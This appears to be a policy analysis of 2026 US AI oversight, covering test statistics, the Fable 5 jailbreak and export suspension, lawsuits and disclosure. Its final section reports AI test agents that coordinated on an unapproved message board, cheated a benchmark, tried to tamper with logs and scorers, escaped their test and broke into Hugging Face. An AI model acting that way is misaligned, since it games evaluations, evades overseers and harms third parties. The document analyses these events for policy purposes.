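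Before the June 26 launch, OpenAI told the government about its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it limited the launch to a preview for a small group of trusted partners and told the government about their participation. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

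The public therefore waited 13 days, a short time compared with the months that developers spend training and testing a model. The wait came after the trusted partners had access, a stage for which the June order sets no time limit, so the 30-day cap would not have protected OpenAI from a much longer delay.

The approval also does not show that GPT-5.6 was secure. OpenAI's own August figures showed that hidden instructions still sometimes worked on agents running on it. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the federal review is designed to test how well a model can attack other systems. A model whose hacking ability is too weak to concern the NSA could still be easy to hijack.

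*'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that by June 24, OpenAI, Google and others had given the government early access to their latest models for review, and the White House was urging Meta to do the same. Google said on July 21 that it had let the government see its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

### What a short test can establish

Suppose that government testers try n attacks on a model and none of them succeeds. The true success rate, p, could still be above zero, because the testers may just have been lucky. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, the probability that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

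> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small, and e⁻³ is about 0.05. For 300 attempts, the bound is:

> 3/300 = 0.01 = 1%

If the true rate were 1%, the testers would see 300 failures in a row about 5% of the time. They can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is far below, because at a true rate of 0.5% they would still see 300 failures in a row 22% of the time. Attackers can do a lot of damage even at a rate just under 1%, since someone who made 100,000 attempts could expect nearly 1,000 successes.

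Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many attempts. To bring it down to 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success, or 1,000 a day for a month. That is feasible for jailbreaks, because software can send the requests and check the answers. It is much harder for long tasks, such as the simulated network intrusion that Britain's AI Security Institute ran ten times on Mythos Preview. If a model failed all ten attempts at such a task, the exact upper bound on its success rate would be 26%.

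These figures also assume that the test attacks are a fair sample of the attacks the model will face after release. Attackers who adapt break this assumption, because they change their approach when an attack fails and repeat what works. The risk then depends on whether any effective attack exists and how hard it is to find, and the average success rate of the testers' attacks is a poor measure of either.

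The commissioned test of Claude Code, in which no attack succeeded, shows how far off the bound can be. If all 720 runs had been independent, the upper bound would have been 3/720, or about 0.4%. Repeated runs of one scenario are not really independent, so a more cautious tester might count only the 72 scenarios, which gives about 4%. Both figures apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, and the attack that Johann Rehberger later designed succeeded more than half the time.

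Backdoors cause a similar problem. A tester who ran 300 samples on the poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained, without knowing the trigger, would see nothing wrong at least 83% of the time (0.9994³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.835). With more samples, the tester would eventually find a few odd results, but would still not learn how often the attack worked for someone who knew the trigger.

Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar weakness. A model that fails to write an exploit in a government laboratory may succeed later, when users have given it better tools or learned how to instruct it. But a single confirmed success is strong evidence that the model has the ability, so short tests are much better at finding dangerous abilities than at ruling them out.

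Government tests also help officials compare models, as long as testers try equally hard to break each one. But outsiders can judge a result only if they know how many attempts the testers made and what kind. The benchmark for the June order's review is classified, and CAISI has stopped publishing its reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for relying on "verifiable evidence" instead of trust in institutions.

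A better argument for the review is that it could give defenders a head start, like the one Anthropic gave its partners with Mythos Preview. But the order's 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so most of the patching would have to happen afterward. Patching may also take longer than a month, because organizations install patches slowly.

### Is the review voluntary or a license in practice?

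The June order cannot create a licensing system by itself, and a company that ignores the framework breaks no law. Just Security points out that the White House cited no statute that would let it require permits for AI models, and predicts that courts would quickly block a permit requirement without one.

Companies also have their own reasons to take part. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to government testing in 2024, well before anyone used export controls against an American model. An OpenAI executive told Politico in June that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. Just Security suggests that leading developers gain legitimacy from working with the government and can help write rules that smaller rivals will struggle to meet. On this view, companies take part voluntarily, but the public should still worry about the terms.

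The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only." It concedes that no single step created a licensing system but says that the steps together did. The administration forced Anthropic's models off the market less than two weeks after disclaiming any licensing power. OpenAI then limited its launch when asked and waited for approval. The think tank sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. A source told Axios, in milder terms, that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces."

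Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an opponent of AI regulation on the right, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy, as Nolan reported. The Center for American Progress, which supports regulation, describes the system in the same terms but, unlike Thierer, wants Congress to replace it with clear rules, including a limited power to restrict dangerous models.

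The two sides are partly talking about different things, because letting the government test a model is a separate decision from delaying its launch until officials approve. There is fairly good evidence that testing is voluntary, but much weaker evidence that companies can freely choose their launch dates, at least for the few that make the most capable closed models. Altman's "bad news" comment suggests he did not feel free to refuse, and the government had shown two weeks earlier that it could remove a model it objected to.

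Still, GPT-5.6 is only one case, and it came before the framework was finished. OpenAI may have accepted a short delay because it wanted good relations with the government, or because it shared some of the concerns. If a leading developer launched a model despite a request to wait and faced no consequences, the claim of a de facto license would look much weaker.

If the system does work like a license, it lacks the protections that usually come with one. Developers of frontier models face a classified threshold, no deadline for the final approval and no publicly known appeal process. This also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but the order would not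 prevent it.

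## Restricting a model after release

The June 2026 order created no power to remove a model already in use. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used such a power under export law against two models that Anthropic had released on June 9, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

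### What the jailbreak allowed

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the government.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the finding. The technique got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models, and many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic named, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

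Anthropic had been less forthcoming at first. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of June 12, described only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities and did not mention any exploit code. The comparison with other models also comes from Anthropic, which had the most to lose, but anyone with Amazon's report could easily check it by running the same requests on the same models.

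More than 80 security executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, backed Anthropic in an open letter on June 14, and the number of signatories later passed 100. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* summarizes their argument that models of this class are not uniquely good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic itself does not go that far, since it describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. There is better support for the narrower claim that this jailbreak released none of that extra ability.

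### The letter of June 12

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that, until further notice, it needed a license before sending either model abroad or providing it to any "foreign person" anywhere. The term covers people in the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, so it included some of Anthropic's staff. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited a risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models but gave no supporting facts.

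The order let Americans keep using both models, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The company therefore shut off both models for everyone within hours.

The government may have expected this. An official told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government strengthened its own defenses. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that officials wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too and used export controls to do so. The official's remark supports that reading, since concern about foreign users alone would not explain a need to lock the model down. Reddie mentions that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic.

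Cutting off partners' access to Mythos 5 is harder to explain. The jailbreak bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but these partners already had a version with fewer safeguards. Ending their access did not fix the weakness Amazon had found, and the people fixing flaws lost a tool for finding them.

### How access returned

Commerce eased the controls in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that the talks had brought "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners. He dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also quotes a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. Lutnick gave no details of these.

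Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to both models on July 1, ending a 19-day public outage. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the same period loosely.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The weaker Opus 4.8 answers any request the classifier blocks. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for federal tests.

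The fix dealt with one jailbreak technique. Anthropic still expected people to find others, and had told customers so when it launched Fable 5. Commerce must therefore have accepted some remaining risk when it lifted the controls, but it has not said how much.

### How one company can be told it needs a license

Export rules usually work through public lists of controlled items, but Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also write privately to a single company to say that a particular export now needs a license. This "is informed" letter, as lawyers call it, takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that normally comes before a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese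 buyers. No earlier letter had covered all foreigners everywhere.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, allows such a letter when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries. That text covers a worry about Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, but it doesn't cover a ban on access by a Canadian hospital unless the hospital is likely to pass the model on. Officials must also review license applications under the rule with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic's right to apply was unlikely to help it.

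The second provision is section 4817 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Congress limited it to technologies the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. In a June 18 letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process, whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

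### Does export law fit a hosted model?

Customers of Fable 5 send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back, but they never receive the model itself. Whether this is an export depends on what, if anything, crosses the border. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) looks separately at the weights, the outputs and access to the running model.

Export controls fit a model's weights best, because the weights are the technology itself and sending them abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense. Giving them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco could be a "deemed export", because the rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a shipment to that person's home country. But a control on the weights would not affect ordinary users, who never see them. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some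 who are needed to repair the safeguards.

Model outputs are a more promising basis for applying the regulations to users. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools. A working exploit might therefore qualify, but a summary of a novel would not. However, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not mention any type of output or any controlled item that the outputs would help someone build.

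The government's position is weakest on access, which is what the letter actually cut off. BIS stated in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone does not count as releasing it. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says companies have relied on that understanding for nearly twenty years.

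Commerce could answer that access to a model gives away more than access to a cloud server, because a rival can train a copy on the model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model from its answers should be treated differently.

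Congress also seems to have thought the law fell short. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Sen. McCormick, 2025), which announced the Senate version, states that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access.

Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, which examines the letter's text, calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain." The essay's later judgment seems right for a ban on all foreign access, though a narrower order on the weights would have been much easier to defend.

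The Harvard essay may understate how far a federal sanctions law limits export rules. The law protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from trade bans, and the essay treats export rules as free of that limit. But section 4817 expressly bars Commerce from using that section to control anything the sanctions law protects. If a court decided that a model or its answers were informational materials, the department would lose one of its two legal grounds.

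No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a company that used the models, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the statute companies normally use to contest agency actions, so a future challenger would probably have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

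Commerce took a safer approach in November, when it restricted remote use of advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new license requirement applies to chips for data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, among others. Chips are physically shipped, so the department did not have to claim that using a computer from abroad is an export. The same approach would not work for a model that runs on servers in Virginia, because using it involves no shipment.

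### How serious must a jailbreak be?

Anthropic argued on June 12 that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by every leading developer. It suspects that no company can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak. Reddie agrees that such a standard is unattainable, and NIST's taxonomy supports this view. A rule against any model that can be jailbroken would therefore ban every model. The government never said it was applying this rule, but it did not state a different one.

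David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown officials a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

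The case for the suspension is stronger than Anthropic's statements suggest, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Only safeguards separate Fable 5 from the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5, and officials who learn of one hole in them cannot know right away how many others there are. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export attorney Loveless (2026) describes a sweeping suspension as the conservative choice on this view, stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. The Center for American Progress, the think tank that has criticized the episode most sharply, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

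Still, acting first is cautious only if the suspension does little damage. This one interrupted a service with hundreds of millions of users, some of whom used it to secure their own software. Officials could also have learned a lot in a few hours by trying Amazon's requests on GPT-5.5, which stayed on the market during the suspension.

After access returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The grade depends on the total score across four questions. The table applies these questions to Amazon's finding as Anthropic described it. The judgments in the last column are rough.

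| Question | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts | Apparently no further |
| On how many targets and tasks does it work? | Many kinds of attack | Few |
| How much effort does an attack take once someone has the technique? | Success on the first or second try | Probably little |
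| How easily can an attacker get the technique? | It is public, or easy to stumble on | Reported privately, but perhaps easy to rediscover |

The first question, which measures uplift, outweighs the rest. If there is no uplift, scoring stops and the finding gets a 0, however easy the jailbreak is to use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same output today would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

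This question should come first because removing Fable 5 does not make anyone safer if attackers can get identical help from a model that remains available. Most of the disagreement in June arose because Sacks described what the jailbreak produced, while Anthropic described how much it added to the help attackers could already get from other models.

The scale has weaknesses as a trigger for government action. A developer should not be the only one to grade jailbreaks of its own product. As with NIST's test of marginal risk, the baseline also rises with each release, so nobody might ever have to withdraw a model. A narrow jailbreak may be the first sign of a broad one, but a score based on the reported examples would not reflect that. Anthropic lets graders raise a score for reasons like these but not lower it. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using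 to devastate power grids or banks, which sets a very high bar for an emergency.

Ease matters most after a jailbreak passes the first test. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a range of harmful abilities, might take a skilled team months to find and then work for anyone who reads about it. The government would have good reason to suspend a model if independent testers confirmed that a jailbreak gave broad, expert-level help unavailable elsewhere, and the developer could not block it within days. For a narrow finding, a deadline for a fix would be more proportionate. CISA already grades ordinary software flaws this way and gives agencies as little as three days to fix the worst. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding justified a deadline at most.

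The government's choice of target also weakened its case. According to Rozenshtein, it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. The Brennan Center adds that Commerce acted before the testing process in the June order could have started. None of this proves retaliation, and the quick settlement counts somewhat against it. But without a published threshold, nobody outside the government can tell whether it would have sent the same letter over the same jailbreak in a competitor's model.

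### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

Consumer protection law offers a slower way to act on a released model. In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began over the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and force changes in how it designs its models.

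The FTC has not announced charges against either company. To win a deception case, it would have to show that a company made a claim or omitted something in a way likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It would not have to prove intent. A jailbreak alone would not be enough to prove deception. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 would have jailbreaks, so a case against it would be harder to win than one against a company that advertises its model as safe without qualification. The deception standard therefore also gives developers a reason to promise less, whether or not they improve their safeguards.

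The FTC can also act against unfair practices if it shows that they cause, or are likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Weak safeguards could meet this test, but it applies less clearly to misuse because the victim of a hacker who uses Claude is often not Anthropic's customer. It applies better to agent hijacking because the person whose email leaks is usually the one using the product.

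If the FTC wins or settles a case, it can require a company to stop a practice, build a security program and submit to outside assessments for years. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the resulting order.

### State lawsuits

State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC by suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June, and eight more states followed on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), the states' central claim is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different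 ages and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

These cases still concern safeguards, though most don't involve misuse in the federal sense, because the people harmed were often the users themselves. The states can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its tests and complaint records showed, and a large gap would be strong evidence of deception. Proving that a chatbot caused a particular suicide is much harder, since many other things affect a person in crisis.

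California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July break-in at Hugging Face by the company's agents. The state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so there is no criminal user to blame. The dispute will probably depend on what OpenAI knew beforehand. Earlier incidents in which its agents left their test environments would help California, while OpenAI could argue that no developer had seen an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents.

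| | Export control letter | FTC case | State lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government must show | An unacceptable risk of use by certain foreign military intelligence services | Deception, or substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid and benefits do not outweigh | Depends on state law; the 2026 suits allege false assurances of safety or foreseeable harm |
| Who weighs the evidence first | The officials who issue the letter | The FTC or a federal judge | A judge or jury |
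| What it can lead to | A license requirement, with criminal penalties for ignoring it | Changes to a company's practices, with penalties mainly for later violations | Court orders and, under most consumer laws, civil penalties |
| Typical speed | Hours | Months or years | Months or years |

An export control letter can restrict a model quickly and requires almost no public evidence. Courts test the evidence thoroughly, but lawsuits usually come after the harm. The FTC and the states can shorten that delay by asking a judge for a temporary order while a case continues. They would have to present evidence and let the company respond. In a case like Fable 5's, the judge could have first considered whether GPT-5.5 gave the same answers.

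## Reporting vulnerabilities and incidents

Researchers and companies have spent decades working out who should report flaws in ordinary software, to whom, and when. That process suits AI flaws poorly. The White House only began demanding reports of harm by AI agents in October 2026.

### How ordinary software flaws get fixed

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually follows a routine called coordinated disclosure:

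1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the developer, with steps for reproducing it.
2. The developer follows the steps and confirms that the flaw is real.
3. The developer or another authorized body gives the flaw an identifier, called a CVE number, in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.
4. The developer releases a fixed version.
5. Researcher and developer publish the details, and customers check whether they run an affected version.

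Researchers often give a developer about 90 days before they publish a flaw, because without a deadline the developer could leave it unfixed indefinitely. If a flaw affects many companies' products, a coordinator can pass the report among them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University does this through a platform called VINCE.

EchoLeak fit the vulnerability reporting process well, even though it was a prompt injection. Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711. Only one company's product was at risk, and Microsoft could block the route by which Copilot leaked data without fixing the model's tendency to follow hidden instructions.

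### An AI flaw in the same process

A harder case is the attack template from Gray Swan's competition that, with small changes, worked on nine models. Suppose a researcher finds a similar template outside any competition and wants to report it.

When a vulnerability affects models from several developers, and many other companies build agents on those models, it is not obvious who should receive the report. If the researcher tells only the developers, the other companies stay exposed, but if the researcher tells everyone affected, the information will probably leak. Chip makers had this problem with Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that affected most modern processors. Google's researchers reported them privately in mid-2017, and the flaws became public in January 2018, several days before the companies planned to publish.

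Confirming the flaw is the next difficulty. If the template succeeds on 4% of attempts against one model, a developer who tries it 20 times has a 44% chance of seeing nothing wrong:

> 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44

The developer would need 74 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A useful report therefore has to give the number of attempts and successes, the exact model version, and the tools the agent had. Even then, the developer may have updated the model in the meantime, and a run of failures could mean only that the update blocks this particular wording.

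A CVE record normally lists the affected versions of a product. Assigning nine separate CVE numbers would record a shared weakness as nine unrelated bugs. If the method had a single number, its record would need a list of affected models, which nobody could complete because most models and agents have never been tested against the template.

A developer also cannot release a version that fully fixes the flaw. It can train the model against the template or add a classifier, as Anthropic did after Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, but an attacker can keep rewording the request. If the model's weights are public, people running downloaded copies may never install any protection.

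Publishing a software vulnerability is usually safe once customers can install a patch. Publishing the exact text of an adversarial prompt, however, would give attackers a working tool. Keeping the attack secret would leave other developers unaware of it, even though such attacks often work on several models. The best compromise is probably to publish the general method and its success rates, and to share the exact text privately with developers who can test against it.

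No established channel exists for that kind of sharing. Amazon took its Fable 5 finding to the government, which then forced the model off the market. A researcher who only wants a flaw fixed might hesitate to report it if the report could lead to a shutdown.

### Legal protection for people who report

Testing someone else's system can look like hacking. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. This is a policy and not a law, so it does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

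Some AI research does not clearly count as security testing. A researcher who gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's files is clearly testing security, but one who checks whether it gives biased or dangerous advice may not be, even though the finding could matter more. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt that second kind of research on generative AI from copyright law's ban on bypassing technical locks.

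The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 separately protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats, provided they first remove irrelevant personal details. It also exempts what they share with the government from public records requests and limits how regulators can use it. Congress let the act lapse for several weeks in the fall of 2025 and then renewed it for short periods, so companies have to check that the protection is in force when they share information.

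The act's definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates a consumer product's terms of service, which is all that many jailbreaks do. A company that warns its competitors about a way to steal data from AI agents is probably protected, but it is much less clear whether the act protects a warning about a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon.

### The information-sharing center and Gold Eagle

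In the 2025 Action Plan, the White House proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks and power companies already use similar centers to warn one another about attacks. An AI center would be a natural place to share the template's exact text, but more than sixteen months after the proposal, there is little public sign of the center.

The clearinghouse for software flaws is further along. Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury until July 2, 2026, to form it with AI companies and infrastructure operators on a voluntary basis. One of its jobs is to keep different organizations from scanning the same software and reporting the same bugs.

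The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle and announced that the clearinghouse had already begun collecting flaws and ranking them by urgency. It did not say how many flaws Gold Eagle had received, confirmed or helped to fix. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the clearinghouse collects AI-generated reports and passes selected ones to VINCE, where CERT/CC coordinates disclosure with the software's developers.

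By September the plan seemed to have shrunk. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) described an effort centered on VINCE instead of the broader system officials presented in July. It also reported doubts about whether the Treasury has the authority to coordinate this work and whether CERT/CC can handle the number of reports that AI will generate.

The doubt about capacity is well founded, because developers were already far behind in patching the flaws that Mythos Preview had found by April. Finding more flaws faster does little good unless someone fixes them. Gold Eagle could still help by removing duplicate reports and telling volunteer programmers which ten bugs to fix first. But a central store of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service, a risk that Faegre Drinker also mentions.

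Companies do not yet know what legal protection they have when they report to Gold Eagle. Because official guidance had not appeared by July, the law firm K&L Gates advised them that month to consider confidentiality, their contracts and whether regulators could use the information. The 2015 act generally protects sharing with the government only through a channel that Homeland Security runs, but the Treasury leads the clearinghouse.

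Gold Eagle is mainly meant to address flaws that AI can find in ordinary software. It was not designed for flaws in AI models, so the researcher with the template would still have to contact each developer separately.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

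The independent evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research later investigated the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, had used an unapproved message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout the ExploitGym benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

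METR found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. It concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the benchmark, though early reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

The intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software Hugging Face uses to process data, which let the agents run their own code there. They then gained wider permissions and moved through the company's internal systems, taking tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. At least one agent refused to take part. A LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes this agent noticing in its reasoning that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets, and calling this "malicious."

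The order in which people learned of the problem matters for reporting policy:

- June 27: A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the test could continue (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).
- July 16: Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. It knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on.
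- July 21: OpenAI identified the models as its own.
- August 26: OpenAI published a technical report, which revealed that the agents had also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another service.

Hugging Face went public without knowing whose agents had attacked it. A rule requiring companies to report only confirmed harm to outsiders might not have covered the June 27 alert. Aviation regulators also collect reports of near misses, and a similar rule for AI could have brought in outside help ten days before the period that METR examined. It would also produce many reports of odd but harmless behavior, which is what OpenAI's staff evidently thought they were seeing.

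According to an excerpt of the report published by beSpacific (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and concentrated on July 7 to 13. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week but weaker evidence of how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings.

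OpenAI argued in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe, but the agents came from an internal test without those guardrails. Sources told Axios that the government's August framework for reviewing models has no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that models cause before they are released (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

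### When there is no human attacker

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, whereas most federal policy on AI security assumes that a person directs the attack. The table shows how three kinds of incident fit the main federal measures.

| Federal measure | A user hacks with AI | An outsider hijacks an agent | An agent attacks on its own |
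|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal enforcement under the June order | Covered | Covers the outsider | Poor fit |
| Gold Eagle | Covers the software flaw used | Covers ordinary software flaws | Covers the software flaw used |
| Voluntary incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| White House statement of October 9 | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered |

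A company often cannot tell on the first day which category an incident belongs in. Hugging Face saw an AI system inside its network, which could have belonged to a criminal, a hijacked customer or a careless laboratory. If a reporting rule depends on the cause, companies have to identify it before anyone has investigated. It would be better to base the first report on what happened to the victim and establish the cause later.

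Reporting rules may also miss incidents that begin in tests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes a House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require reports of certain serious events only when they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing." The agents escaped from such a test, so a developer could argue that the incident was exempt, even though Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in the test.

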